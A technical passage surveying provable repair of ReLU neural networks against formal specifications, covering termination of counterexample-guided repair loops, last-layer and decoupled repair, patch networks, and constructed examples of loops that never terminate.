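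The condition still holds when requirements are joined by "and", since the minimum of concave functions is concave, so a specification can set several ceilings at once. Joining them by "or" can break it, because the maximum of concave functions need not be concave. Comparisons between outputs can break it too. If an ACAS Xu network were input-convex, the ceiling of 1,500 on "clear of conflict" would meet the condition, but the rule that this score must never be the highest would not, because it compares convex functions with one another, and the difference between two convex functions need not be concave. Requiring a convex output also severely restricts what a network can learn, so few networks in use will meet the condition by accident.

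Quasi-concavity, which is slightly weaker than concavity, is enough for the argument. It means that the value of g at any point of a segment is at least the lower of its values at the two ends. A single neuron has this property whether the specification bounds it from above or below. Theorem 4.4 also covers some functions that are not quasi-concave, such as the product x₁·x₂ on a box around zero.

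### Why any old counterexample is not enough

The theorems for linear models and single neurons require the verifier to find a worst input. Proposition 4.5 of Boetius and colleagues shows that the loop can fail to stop with an early-exit verifier, even for a model with one weight. The model computes θ − x for x between 0 and 1, and its output must be at least 0. The objective J to minimize is |θ|, so the solution is θ = 1.

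The loop starts at θ = 0, where every positive x is a counterexample. Suppose that in round N the verifier returns x = 1/2 − 1/(N + 2). The removal step picks the θ closest to zero that satisfies all the stored constraints, which is the largest counterexample so far. The loop then runs like this:

| Round | Counterexample returned | New θ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 3/10 | 3/10 |
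| 10 | 5/12 | 5/12 |
| 100 | 25/51 | 25/51 |

Each new point is larger than the current θ, so it is a genuine counterexample. But the loop runs forever, and θ approaches the wrong value without ever reaching 1/2. An optimal verifier would return x = 1 in the first call, and the second call would succeed.

A real verifier would probably not return a sequence of counterexamples that leads θ to the wrong limit. If it picked a random point between θ and 1 each time, it would halve the remaining distance on average, and θ would approach 1. But in exact arithmetic θ would never reach 1, because θ always equals some counterexample the verifier has returned, and it equals 1 only if the verifier returns exactly 1. The loop can therefore run forever even with an ordinary verifier, as long as that verifier never returns the corner. Boetius and colleagues saw no sign of endless loops in their experiments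 with an early-exit verifier, and margins and finite precision can explain some of that.

The verifier does not have to find the worst corner, though. For a linear model, a program that checks the corners in any order and returns the first one with negative g is a complete, early-exit verifier. The lemma applies to it because all its counterexamples come from C. In the example it would return x = 1, the only corner that can fail for θ between 0 and 1.

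Proposition 4.5 seems to conflict with a result of Jha and Seshia on program synthesis. They compare a verifier that returns arbitrary counterexamples with one that returns the smallest in some fixed order, and prove that the loop can succeed on exactly the same sets of candidate programs with either one. Boetius and colleagues regard their worst counterexamples as a special case of this idea. But Jha and Seshia encode inputs as natural numbers, and only finitely many natural numbers are smaller than a given one, whereas infinitely many real numbers lie between 1/2 and 1. They also allow any computable method of proposing new candidates, while the repair loop always takes the weights with the lowest J. In the example, a removal step that overshot each counterexample by 0.1 would reach 1 within ten rounds, whatever the verifier returned.

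### Repair without a loop

If C is known and small, the loop is unnecessary. One can impose g(θ, v) ≥ 0 for every v in C and solve the removal step once. The solution satisfies the whole specification, so it needs no verification.

Boetius and colleagues did this for learned database indexes, which predict a key's position in a sorted list with a model instead of searching a tree. They built ten indexes, each for 190,000 random integers between 0 and a million. In each index, a small neural network assigns a key to one of ten linear models, which predicts the key's position. The specification allows the prediction to be off by at most ε positions, for every key in the list and for the integers between it and its neighbours.

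This gives one interval of inputs per key. The prediction is bounded above and below at each of the interval's two corners, so each key contributes four linear inequalities. A model that covers about 19,000 keys has roughly 76,000 inequalities to satisfy but only two unknowns, a slope and an intercept. The training loss is the mean squared error, which is convex and quadratic, so the repair is a quadratic program that standard software solves directly.

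They compared this method with SpecRepair and with Ouroboros, a repair tool designed for such indexes, on the 100 linear models. The success rates include models that met the specification from the start:

| Method | ε = 100 | ε = 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Ouroboros | 30% | 77% |
| SpecRepair | 58% | 94% |
| Quadratic programming | 72% | 97% |

The quadratic program has a solution exactly when some linear model satisfies the specification with a safety margin of 0.01 positions, which Boetius and colleagues added to guard against rounding errors. The 28% of models that it could not repair at ε = 100 therefore either cannot be repaired or can be repaired only with a smaller margin. SpecRepair failed to repair about 14 of the 72 repairable models, and Ouroboros about 42.

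These failures do not contradict Theorem 4.3, because neither tool meets its conditions. Ouroboros adds the counterexamples to the training data and fits the line again to all of it, so the new line can still violate the specification at a stored counterexample. SpecRepair's removal step, as noted earlier, does not guarantee an exact solution either. The experiment also capped SpecRepair at two repair steps and Ouroboros at five. The comparison shows that solving the problem exactly repairs more models, but not how many rounds an exact loop would have needed. It also does not show which method is fastest, because the implementations did not allow a fair comparison of running times.

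Listing all the corners in advance works when there are only a few inputs. A box with five inputs has 32 corners, but a box around a 28 × 28 pixel image has 2^784, or about 10^236, far too many to write down as constraints. For a linear model, the loop is still practical at that size. The verifier finds the worst corner by using the sign of each input's coefficient to choose an end of that input's range, and the loop stores only the corners the verifier has found. The lemma guarantees that the loop stops, but its bound of 10^236 rounds is too large to be a useful estimate of how long that takes.

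## Repair with the linear regions held fixed

A network with two or more neurons can have its worst input at a kink inside the input set, so the corners of the input set may not include it. But if the removal step can't move the kinks, the vertices of the linear regions are a finite list of candidates that stays valid in every round.

### A lemma for shared subdivisions

We divide the input set X, a bounded polytope, into finitely many smaller polytopes, called cells, before the loop starts. We assume that g is affine in x on every cell, for all the weights θ that the removal step may choose. An affine function on a cell is lowest at a corner, so the worst input is always a corner of some cell, whatever θ is. The finite-candidate lemma from the previous section therefore applies, with C as the set of all cell corners, and the loop ends within |C| + 1 verification calls.

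A linear model is the special case with one cell, X itself. As before, we count faces instead of corners if the verifier may return any of several tied points. It is also still enough for g to be concave on each cell, which allows conditions joined by "and".

"Or" is harder, because it turns g into a maximum of outputs, which has a kink wherever two outputs are equal. This kink can move even when every neuron switches where it did before. For example, if g = max(ax, 1 − x) − 1 for x between 0 and 1, where a is a weight in the last layer, the lowest point is at x = 1/2 when a = 1 and at x = 1/4 when a = 3. The first section added such a maximum to the network as one more ReLU neuron, which is fine for a single verification. But that neuron comes after the last layer, so its kink moves when the last layer changes, and the lemma doesn't apply.

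### Changing only the last layer

Let h₁(x), …, hₘ(x) be the outputs of the last hidden layer. A network with one output computes

f(x) = v₁·h₁(x) + … + vₘ·hₘ(x) + c

The functions hⱼ and the activation regions depend only on the earlier layers. If the removal step may change only the weights vⱼ and the bias c, these regions stay fixed, and f is affine on each of them for every choice of v and c. Their intersections with X serve as the cells in the lemma.

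The removal step also gets easier. At a stored input, the values hⱼ(x) are known numbers, so the output is linear in v and c, and there is no activation pattern to guess. The removal step is a quadratic program if J is the sum of the squared changes, and a linear program if J is the sum of the absolute changes or the largest single change.

*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) reports that Goldberger and colleagues' method changes only the output layer, so the linear regions stayed fixed during the ACAS Xu run that Goldberger and colleagues gave up on after several days. For a specification without "or", and with a verifier that returned a worst vertex each time, their loop would have been certain to stop in exact arithmetic. They used an early-exit verifier, so the guarantee doesn't quite cover their run, and it wouldn't have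 made any single verification faster.

A network with two hidden neurons shows the loop at work:

f(x) = v₁·max(0, x − 1/2) + v₂·max(0, 1/2 − x) + c

The output must be at least 0 for every x between 0 and 1. Both neurons have their kink at 1/2, so the cells are the two halves of the interval and the only candidates are 0, 1/2 and 1. The weights start at v₁ = −2, v₂ = −2.2 and c = 0.25, and J is the sum of the squared changes from these values.

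| Verification call | v₁ | v₂ | c | f(0) | f(1/2) | f(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −2.2 | 0.25 | −0.85 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 2 | −2 | −1.86 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.93 | −0.07 |
| 3 | −1.922 | −1.922 | 0.961 | 0 | 0.961 | 0 |

The first counterexample is x = 0, where the output is v₂/2 + c = −0.85. Least squares splits the correction in proportion to how strongly each weight affects the output, so c rises by 0.68 and v₂ by 0.34. Raising c also raises the output at x = 1, which is almost enough to repair it, but the output there is still −0.07. The second removal step has to satisfy both v₂/2 + c ≥ 0 and v₁/2 + c ≥ 0. The smallest change that does this makes both hold with equality, so v₁ = v₂ = −2c, with c = 8.65/9 ≈ 0.961. The third call finds no counterexample, so repair stops within the lemma's bound of four calls.

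The loop is unnecessary here, because one can impose c ≥ 0, v₁/2 + c ≥ 0 and v₂/2 + c ≥ 0 from the start and solve a single quadratic program. This gives the same solution as the loop, since the condition at the kink, c ≥ 0, holds with strict inequality.

Fixing the regions also rules out some repairs. Suppose the same network must give at least 1 on the interval from 0 to 0.1, at most 0 from 0.2 to 0.3, and at least 1 from 0.4 to 0.5. No last-layer repair exists, because f is a straight line on the interval from 0 to 1/2. Its value at 0.25 is therefore the average of its values at 0.1 and 0.4, which is at least 1. Moving both kinks to 1/4 and choosing v₁ = v₂ = 10 and c = −0.5 satisfies all three conditions. So if the loop's stored constraints have no solution, this shows only that no change to the last layer works.

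### Decoupled networks

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, found a way to change an earlier layer without moving the regions. They first illustrate a problem they call coupling with a network that computes −max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1) for inputs from 0 to 2. The output falls from 0 to −1 and then stays flat. Changing the second neuron's input weight from 1 to 2 gives the flat part a slope of 1 and moves the kink from x = 1 to x = 1/2. Because the weight controls both the slope and the position of the kink, the formula for the output at a given input can change abruptly as the weight varies.

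A decoupled network uses two sets of weights, called channels, so that its output can be changed without changing which neurons are on. The activation channel runs the original network and records which neurons are on. The value channel computes the output with its own weights but uses the activation channel's on/off decisions. If a neuron is on in the activation channel, its partner in the value channel outputs its own weighted sum, even if that sum is negative. Otherwise the partner outputs zero. Both channels start with the same weights, so the decoupled network initially computes the same function as the original.

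Repair changes one layer of the value channel and leaves the activation channel alone. Sotoudeh and Thakur prove two facts about this:

- The regions don't move, and the network stays affine on each of them.
- The output at any fixed input is linear in the changes to that layer.

The second fact holds only when the repair changes a single layer, because weights from two layers would multiply each other. Together, the two facts reduce repair to one linear program, with a set of constraints for each vertex of each region. Its solution is the smallest change to that layer that satisfies the specification. If the program has no solution, no such change exists.

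In the small example, suppose the output must be between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The regions meet at x = 1, so the constraints apply at 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The smallest repair changes only the first neuron's input weight in the value channel, from 1 to 0.8. The output is then −0.8x up to x = 1 and 0.2x − 1 after that.

The linear program has to treat x = 1 twice, once for each region, because a decoupled network can jump where two regions meet. In another repair from the same paper, the output must be between −1 and −0.8 at x = 0.5 and between −0.2 and 0 at x = 1.5. The smallest repair raises the two input weights to 1.6 and about 2.13, which makes the output −1.6 just to the left of x = 1 and about −0.47 just to the right. The repaired network is therefore no longer an ordinary ReLU network, whose output is always continuous. A candidate in the lemma has to be a vertex together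 with a region, but the list of candidates is still finite.

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested this on a digit classifier with three layers and 88,010 weights. It labelled 96.5% of clean test images correctly, but only about 20% of images with artificial fog. Each specification required the network to correctly label every image on the line in image space from a clean digit to its foggy version. One hundred such lines crossed enough regions to produce 16,024 vertices.

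| Repair of 100 lines | Time | Accuracy lost on clean digits | Accuracy gained on other foggy digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second layer | 10 min 56 s | 2.4 points | 42.9 points |
| Last layer | 18 s | 5.9 points | 46.0 points |
| Gradient descent, first setting | 3 s | 31.4 points | 37.7 points |
| Gradient descent, second setting | 2 s | 3.2 points | 60.0 points |

Repairing the last layer needs no decoupling because no neuron comes after it. The repair in the first row, which uses decoupling, lost less accuracy on clean digits than last-layer repair but took much longer. Gradient descent with good settings gained the most accuracy on foggy images, but it trained on points sampled from the lines and gives no guarantee for the points in between.

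The second test used an ACAS Xu network and a rule that allows either of two pieces of advice. A linear program can't express this "or", so Sotoudeh and Thakur required, at each vertex, whichever of the two the original network preferred. This makes the rule stricter, so it can exclude valid repairs. They also used ten two-dimensional slices of the five-dimensional input set instead of the full set, because the algorithm that lists the regions handles only one- and two-dimensional sets on networks of this size.

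The ten slices had more than 150,000 vertices, and the whole repair took 21 seconds. A solution existed only for the last layer, so decoupling didn't help. The repaired network is provably correct on the slices, and all 5,466 test points that were correct before the repair stayed correct. Of another 5,466 inputs that broke the rule before the repair, 290 still did afterward, so the loop would have had to continue with those. A proof for the whole set would have needed its five-dimensional regions, which are far more numerous.

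If the specification is a finite list of inputs, there are no regions to list, and the same linear program works on much larger networks. Sotoudeh and Thakur used it to repair SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 weights, on 752 images that such classifiers commonly get wrong. They found repairs in seven of its ten layers and proved that none existed in two others. The computation for the remaining layer timed out. The best repair took eight and a half minutes and lowered accuracy by 5.3 percentage points.

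### Pinning a polytope inside one region

Another way to get a short list of vertices is to let the weights change but keep all of the network's kinks out of the polytope that the specification covers. The network is then affine on that polytope, so the only candidates are the polytope's own vertices.

*mPOLICE* (Ataei, Cheong and Butscher, 2025) proves that if the input to each ReLU has the same sign at all corners of a polytope, the whole polytope lies in one activation region. The proof goes layer by layer. The input to a first-layer ReLU is affine, so if it has the same sign at all corners, it keeps that sign on the whole polytope. Each first-layer ReLU is therefore either on or off throughout the polytope, which makes the inputs to the second layer's ReLUs affine there, and the argument repeats.

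POLICE, an earlier algorithm by Balestriero and LeCun, uses this fact for a single polytope. At each layer it picks a sign for every neuron and shifts the neuron's bias until the neuron has that sign at every corner. In the worked example above, changing the first neuron to max(0, x) and the second to max(0, −x) would move the kink from 1/2 to 0, the edge of the interval from 0 to 1. The output on the interval is then v₁·x + c, and the only remaining candidates are 0 and 1. The least-squares repair gives v₁ = −1.125 and c = 1.125. The output is now a straight line from 1.125 down to 0, whereas the last-layer repair kept the peak in the middle.

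POLICE doesn't extend well to two separate polytopes. If both have the same activation pattern, they lie in the same region, and because regions are convex, the network is also affine on everything between them. Shifting biases can't always give the polytopes different patterns. Ataei and colleagues give the example of a neuron with sum wx + b, where w is positive, that should be on for x between 0 and 1 and off for x between 2 and 3. The first condition requires b ≥ 0 and the second b ≤ −3w, which is impossible. Their method, mPOLICE, therefore changes weights as well as biases to give each polytope its own pattern.

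Choosing the patterns optimally is NP-hard, so mPOLICE uses a rule of thumb, such as a majority vote among the corners. It then solves a small quadratic program for each layer to enforce the signs. Ataei and colleagues don't prove that these programs always have a solution. They report that the extra steps increased training time by 5% to 25% in their small two-dimensional examples, and that the overhead grows quickly with the width and depth of the network.

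When the signs hold, the network is exactly affine on each polytope but may still violate the specification there. mPOLICE handles the output conditions with a penalty during training, up to a tolerance. In one experiment, a network had to learn the sine function while keeping to a constant value on one interval and staying below −0.5 on another. The measured violation fell from 0.026 to 0.0008, while the error on the rest of the function rose from 0.0044 to 0.0072. Freezing the hidden layers at this point and solving a last-layer repair at the corners of the polytopes would give an exact result, if that repair has a solution.

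*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes another method of this type, architecture-preserving repair (APRNN), which Tao and colleagues published in 2023. APRNN forces the same activation pattern at all corners of the input polytope, then solves a linear program for changes to the last few layers. The repaired network provably satisfies the specification on the whole polytope and, unlike a decoupled network, keeps the original architecture. The time and memory needed depend on the number of corners, and a box with 16 varying inputs has 65,536. Ma and colleagues report that the linear program for such a box had more than a billion coefficients and took over 10,000 seconds and 200 GB of memory to solve. Their own tool competes with APRNN, but the corner count alone makes such heavy computation plausible.

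### Patching one region at a time

Fu and Li leave all the old weights alone and add a small patch network that changes the output on one faulty region and almost nowhere else. They call the method REASSURE. Their example has two inputs between 0 and 1 and computes

f(x) = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

The output must be between 0 and 2. The only faulty region is the one with both neurons on, where f = 3x₁ + x₂ − 1. Its corners are (0.2, 0.4), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0.5, 1), with outputs 0, 2, 3 and 1.5, so only (1, 1) fails.

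The first part of the patch is an affine function p that corrects the output on the faulty region. Fu and Li give p = −x₁/2 − x₂/2, which lowers the output at (1, 1) to 2 but also lowers the output at (0.2, 0.4) to −0.3, below the lower limit. The function p = −x₁ − x₂/3 + 1/3 works because it multiplies the output by 2/3 on the whole region. Its largest change is 1, the smallest possible, because the output at (1, 1) has to fall by 1.

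The second part is a support network s, which is 1 on the region and drops to 0 just outside it. For each side of the region, a pair of ReLUs forms a steep ramp, and one more ReLU combines the ramps. The repaired network computes

f + max(0, p + K·s − K) − max(0, −p + K·s − K)

where K is at least as large as |p| anywhere in the input set. On the region, s is 1 and the added terms equal p. Where s is 0, both added terms are 0 and the output is unchanged. The result is still an ordinary, continuous ReLU network.

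Linear programming can find the best p without a list of corners. An affine function is non-negative on a non-empty polytope exactly when it equals a non-negative constant plus a combination of the polytope's inequalities with non-negative weights. These weights become extra unknowns in the linear program, one for each inequality. A box with 16 inputs has 65,536 corners but only 32 inequalities. The same method works for last-layer repair, because the slope of f on each region is linear in v, but it still requires a list of the regions.

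Fu and Li prove that if the ramps are steep enough, the patch fixes its region without changing any region that doesn't touch it or making a correct neighbour faulty. For a single specification, a suitable p always exists, so a patch, unlike a last-layer repair, can't fail for lack of a solution.

These results imply that a repair loop with patches stops, although Fu and Li don't state this. Suppose each round patches the region of the original network that contains the counterexample. Later patches don't undo that repair, and correct regions stay correct, so the next counterexample must lie in an unpatched faulty region. The number of rounds is therefore at most the number of regions that were faulty at the start. This bound counts the original network's regions because the ramps cut neighbouring regions into smaller pieces. The proof also needs steep enough ramps, and Fu and Li leave calculating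 the required steepness to future work.

One experiment compared REASSURE with decoupled networks on HCAS, a simplified collision-avoidance network with three inputs and five hidden layers of 25 neurons. The network violated a rule for intruders approaching from the left on 87 regions. The experiment measured side effects with the mirror-image rule for intruders from the right, which the network satisfied on 79 regions. The table shows the accuracy after repair (97.9% before) and the share of those 79 regions where the repair broke the mirror-image rule.

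| Regions repaired | REASSURE | Decoupled, first layer | Decoupled, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.1%, none broken | 89.6%, 4% broken | 71.4%, 16% broken |
| 20 | 98.1%, none broken | 83.1%, 8% broken | 70.5%, 66% broken |
| 50 | 98.1%, none broken | 83.8%, 8% broken | 70.5%, 66% broken |
| 87 | 97.8%, none broken | 85.6%, none broken | 70.5%, 66% broken |

The linear program for the decoupled network apparently had no constraints for the 79 correct regions. Adding those constraints would have prevented the damage or shown that no such repair exists. Fu and Li warn that repairs with side effects can go in circles. In *Safe-by-Repair*, Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry (2021) say the same about methods that alternate training and verification, where each retraining can restore one safety property by undoing another. A loop that stores its counterexamples and satisfies all of them exactly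 can't return to an earlier set of faulty weights, but a loop that only retrains can.

Santa Cruz and colleagues avoid the problem for one architecture, whose output is a maximum of minimums of affine functions. They use two convex optimisation problems to correct the network on one faulty input while preserving safety on an already verified set of inputs. Their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the method can miss a repair that exists.

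The main drawback of patching is that it enlarges the network. On HCAS, each patch added 66 parameters on average, so 87 patches added about 5,700 to a network that had about 3,000. A decoupled network only doubles the number of parameters. The patches also add more than a thousand ReLU neurons to the original 125, which makes every later verification harder. For large image networks, Fu and Li start the patch at a hidden layer, where regions have fewer sides. In a modified AlexNet with about 60 million parameters, this added 500,000 parameters on average, about a thousandth of what a patch from the input layer would have needed. The guarantee that distant inputs keep their outputs then holds only for the hidden layer's values, not for the images.

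Patches also fix little beyond their own regions, and Ma and colleagues compare REASSURE to a look-up table. They used it to repair a digit classifier on 100 corrupted images at a time, for 15 types of corruption. The repairs left accuracy on clean digits unchanged, but raised average accuracy on other corrupted images only from 75.3% to 75.4%. Each repair took about 32 minutes.

### Dropping the fixed patterns

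Ma and colleagues criticise all of these methods for relying on fixed activation patterns. Requiring one pattern on a whole input set leaves few possible repairs, as the straight-line example above also shows, and listing corners takes too much computation as the number of inputs grows. They also argue that methods that change only the last few layers have to change them drastically. In one of their tests, a network with a backdoor (a hidden trigger that causes wrong answers) lost nearly 40% of its accuracy when it was repaired with APRNN.

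Repair can keep the hidden layers frozen without listing linear regions. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a tool called PROF, which repairs yes-or-no classifiers that treat people differently because of attributes such as gender. PROF first trains the hidden layers to give similar people similar values. It then freezes those layers, computes linear bounds on their outputs over the whole set of similar people, and changes the last layer by solving a mixed-integer linear program. The solution provably gives everyone in the set the same answer.

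The bounds replace the vertices, but they can be too pessimistic. The paper illustrates this with a network that computes

1 − 0.1·max(0, x₁ + 6x₂) − 0.1·max(0, x₁ − 6x₂)

for x₁ from 0 to 8 and x₂ from −1 to 1. Each neuron can reach 14, so simple interval bounds allow an output of −1.8. The two neurons can't both reach 14 at the same input, though, and the true minimum is −0.6. Raising the output bias by 0.6 would make every output non-negative, but a repair based on the simple bounds would raise it by 1.8. PROF uses tighter bounds that keep track of the inputs, which reduces the excess without removing it in general. A bound-based program can therefore have no solution even when a last-layer repair exists.

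ProRepair, the tool in the 2025 paper on preimage synthesis, goes further and changes the early layers, which moves the regions. For each faulty input, it looks for a small box of hidden-layer values that the later layers map to a correct output. It then trains the early layers by gradient descent until the faulty input's hidden values fall inside the box. To repair a whole input set, ProRepair repeats three steps:

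1. Use linear bounds to find a counterexample in each part of the input set, if the bounds can't prove that part correct.
2. Train the early layers to correct all the counterexamples found.
3. Check each part again, and cut the parts that still lack a proof in half.

In a test on 36 ACAS Xu networks that violate a standard safety property, ProRepair repaired all of them, taking between 1 and 21 seconds each. APRNN repaired 8, even though the researchers had first cut its input set into more than 500 parts by hand. This suggests that requiring fixed patterns excludes many repairs. But the training and test data for ACAS Xu aren't public, so the comparison doesn't show how much the 36 repairs changed the networks' other advice.

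Ma and colleagues prove that any network ProRepair returns satisfies the specification, but not that it always returns one. ProRepair limits the iterations of its training step, and it stops without a repair when it has cut the input set into more than 10,000 parts. The lemma for shared subdivisions can't replace these limits, because each round of training can move the vertices.

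## Why the argument fails when retraining moves the regions

Every bound so far on the number of rounds relies on a finite list of inputs that one can write down before the loop starts. Ordinary retraining changes the weights in every layer, which moves the kinks, so the starting network's linear regions no longer provide such a list. The finite-regions argument has two versions, which fail for different reasons.

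### Two errors

The first version of the argument relies on counting vertices. Each choice of weights θ gives finitely many vertices, but the union of these sets over all rounds may be infinite. In the first section, for example, one removal step moved a kink to a point that was not a vertex before.

Describing the vertices by equations instead of by their coordinates does not save this version. In a network with d inputs, d equations determine a vertex. Each either sets some neuron's sum to zero or puts the input on some side of the input set. There are finitely many such descriptions, and they are the same for all θ. But the store holds points. If it holds x = 0.4, the new weights must give a correct output at 0.4. Once the kink has moved, the description "where the second neuron's sum is zero" fits a different point, which no stored constraint covers.

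The second version of the argument counts activation patterns. There are at most 2^N of them whatever the weights, so this bound still holds after retraining. The argument then relies on each round dealing with one pattern permanently, which would limit the loop to 2^N rounds. But the removal step corrects a single input and may leave the rest of its region faulty. The linear model on the interval from −1 to 1 had only one region, which never moved, and the loop still found a counterexample at each end. The patches in the previous section avoid this problem because each one corrects a whole region and later patches keep it correct. Ordinary retraining doesn't guarantee this, so counterexamples can recur in the same pattern.

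These errors make the argument invalid, but they don't show that the loop can run forever, which would require an example. Retraining a single ReLU neuron also moves its kink, and the neuron has infinitely many possible vertices, yet the loop stops because an endpoint is always among the worst inputs.

### An endless loop on an unbounded input set

Boetius and colleagues proved that the loop can run forever if the input set is unbounded. The core of their proof, Lemma A.1, uses a network with one input x, one weight θ and two outputs:

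y₁ = max(0, −θ) and y₂ = max(0, θ − x)

The specification requires y₁ + y₂ ≥ 1 for every real number x, so

g(θ, x) = max(0, −θ) + max(0, θ − x) − 1

The objective J is y₁, which doesn't depend on x. J is zero for every θ ≥ 0, so the loop starts at one of these values, say θ = 1. At θ = 1, both outputs are zero for every x ≥ 1, so g is −1, its lowest value. The verifier returns one of these inputs, say x = 1. A non-negative θ satisfies the stored constraint exactly when θ ≥ 2. J is still zero for all such θ, so the removal step might choose θ = 2. The verifier can then return x = 2, the removal step can choose θ = 3, and so on.

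The loop never stops, whichever worst input the verifier returns and whichever new θ retraining picks, because every non-negative θ fails for large enough x. Every worst input is at least as large as the current θ, and every new θ exceeds the last counterexample by at least 1. If the verifier returned x = 100 in the first round, θ would jump to 101 or more.

A repair does exist, since every θ ≤ −1 makes y₁ alone at least 1 and so satisfies the specification. Among these, θ = −1 has the lowest J, which is 1. But for any finite set of stored counterexamples, some positive θ satisfies the specification on all of them with J = 0, so the removal step never returns a negative θ. θ therefore moves further from the solution in every round.

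Proposition 4.2 extends the result to a network with two weights, whose outputs are max(0, θ₁θ₂) and max(0, θ₁x + θ₂). With θ₁ = −1, this is the network of the lemma. The proposition is weaker than the lemma because it shows only that some runs never stop. If the removal step ever sets θ₁ to 0, it must also make θ₂ at least 1, and the loop ends. Boetius and colleagues also point out that repair by gradient descent would get stuck even earlier on this network, because the function g is flat around the worst inputs and its gradient gives no direction for correcting them.

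The product θ₁θ₂ makes this an unusual architecture. Boetius and colleagues therefore give a second example with an ordinary two-layer network in which only one bias θ may change:

- The first layer computes h₁ = max(0, θ) and h₂ = max(0, x + 2).
- The second layer computes y₁ = max(0, 2 − h₁) and y₂ = max(0, h₁ − h₂).

The neuron h₁ outputs its bias regardless of the input. With the same specification and J as before, every θ ≥ 2 has J = 0 and every θ ≤ 1 is a repair, so the bias again grows forever.

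These examples depend on unbounded inputs. If x in Lemma A.1 is restricted to values between 0 and 1, the loop stops within three verification calls. The first removal step makes θ at least 1, after which g decreases across the whole interval and the worst input is x = 1. The second removal step makes θ at least 2, which satisfies the specification.

Practical specifications usually have bounded input sets, and Boetius and colleagues list termination for these as an open question in their table of results. Their proof of non-termination doesn't cover this case because it needs counterexamples that grow without bound.

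No later preprint seems to answer this question. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) cites the 2023 results and repeats that the loop has no general guarantee of terminating, but notes that it has worked well in practice. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026) describes a related loop for finding certificates that a system's trajectories converge, and also states limitations on the loop's own convergence. That loop limits each removal step to a fixed number of gradient steps instead of solving it exactly.

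### An endless loop on a bounded input set

Infinitely many counterexamples in a bounded set must accumulate somewhere, and a kink that moves during retraining can produce such a sequence. The example below, its extension and the proofs do not come from a published source and have not been refereed, but they are short enough to check by hand.

Take the function

f_t(x) = max(0, x − t) + max(0, t − x) − t/2

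The two ReLU terms add up to |x − t|, so the graph is a V with its tip at (t, −t/2). The output must be at least 0 for every x between 0 and 1, so g = f_t. The only parameter is t, and J = |t − 1| is smallest at t = 1, so the loop starts there.

The specification holds exactly when t ≤ 0 or t ≥ 2. If t ≤ 0, neither |x − t| nor −t/2 is negative. If 0 < t ≤ 1, the tip is in the interval and below zero. If t > 1, the lowest output is t/2 − 1, at x = 1, so t must be at least 2. The best repairs are therefore t = 0 and t = 2, both with J = 1.

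With an optimal verifier and an exact removal step, the loop runs like this:

| Round | t before | Worst input | g there | t after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1/2 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 4/9 |
| 3 | 4/9 | 4/9 | −2/9 | 8/27 |
| 10 | 0.026 | 0.026 | −0.013 | 0.017 |
| 100 | 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ | −1.8 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

The worst input is always the tip, x = t. In the removal step, each stored input x requires |x − t| ≥ t/2. If t ≤ x, this means t ≤ (2/3)x, and if t > x, it means t ≥ 2x. So each stored input x rules out every t strictly between (2/3)x and 2x.

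The first stored input, 1, rules out the values between 2/3 and 2. The second, 2/3, rules out those between 4/9 and 4/3. Each new interval contains the lower end of the one before, so after n rounds the store rules out everything between (2/3)ⁿ and 2. Of the remaining values, t = (2/3)ⁿ is the closest to 1, with J below 1, while t = 2 has J = 1. The removal step therefore chooses (2/3)ⁿ, which is positive, and the verifier finds the new tip below zero. This happens in every round, so the loop never stops.

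No tie-breaking rule prevents this, because each round has a single worst input and a single best t. By contrast, in the earlier single-neuron example, where the weight could keep doubling, a verifier that broke ties in favor of corners would have ended the loop.

The values of t approach 0, which is a correct repair, but never reach it. Each removal step corrects the output at the old tip by sliding the tip to the left, which leaves a violation two thirds as large at the new tip. A margin or a tolerance would stop this run, as a later section shows. The loop would also stop if the removal step returned a merely local minimiser that happened to be t = 2.

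This example shows both errors. From the second round on, the interval always has two regions, from 0 to t and from t to 1, and three vertices, 0, t and 1. But the union of the vertex sets over all rounds is infinite, since it contains 0, 1, 2/3, 4/9, 8/27 and so on. The activation patterns are the same in every round, with one neuron on to the left of the tip and the other on to the right. After each removal step, all the stored inputs lie in the right-hand region and have correct outputs, and the next counterexample is that region's left vertex.

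### The same function as an ordinary network

In the formula for f_t, the parameter t appears three times, and an ordinary network would have a separate parameter in each place. Borrowing the neuron that ignores its input from Boetius and colleagues, one can build the function so that t appears only once:

- The first layer computes h₁ = max(0, t) and h₂ = max(0, x).
- The second layer computes z₁ = max(0, h₂ − h₁), z₂ = max(0, h₁ − h₂) and z₃ = max(0, h₁).
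- The output is z₁ + z₂ − z₃/2.

This is a standard fully connected ReLU network, and t is the bias of its first neuron, whose input weight is 0. For t ≥ 0 and x ≥ 0, the output equals f_t(x). For negative t, h₁ is zero and the output is x, which satisfies the specification. However, these values of t have J above 1, and the removal step never chooses them. So if only t may change, the loop goes through the same values as before. The network has five ReLU neurons and up to 32 patterns, but from the second round on, only two occur at more than one point.

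The loop can also run forever when the objective is an ordinary squared error instead of |t − 1|. Let J be the squared error on a single training example with input 0 and target 1/2. For t ≥ 0, the network's output at x = 0 is t/2, so J = (t − 1)²/4, which is smallest for the same values of t as |t − 1|. For negative t the error is 1/4, no better than at t = 0. The loop therefore produces 1, 2/3, 4/9 and so on, as before.

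### All weights free

Freezing every parameter but one is a strong restriction. If the output bias could change too, raising it by 1/2 at the start would lift the whole V and end the loop after one round. This leaves the question of whether the loop can run forever when the removal step may change every parameter.

The network has 17 parameters, counting the weights that are zero. Let S be the sum of the absolute changes in the 16 parameters other than t, and let

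J = |t − 1| + M·S

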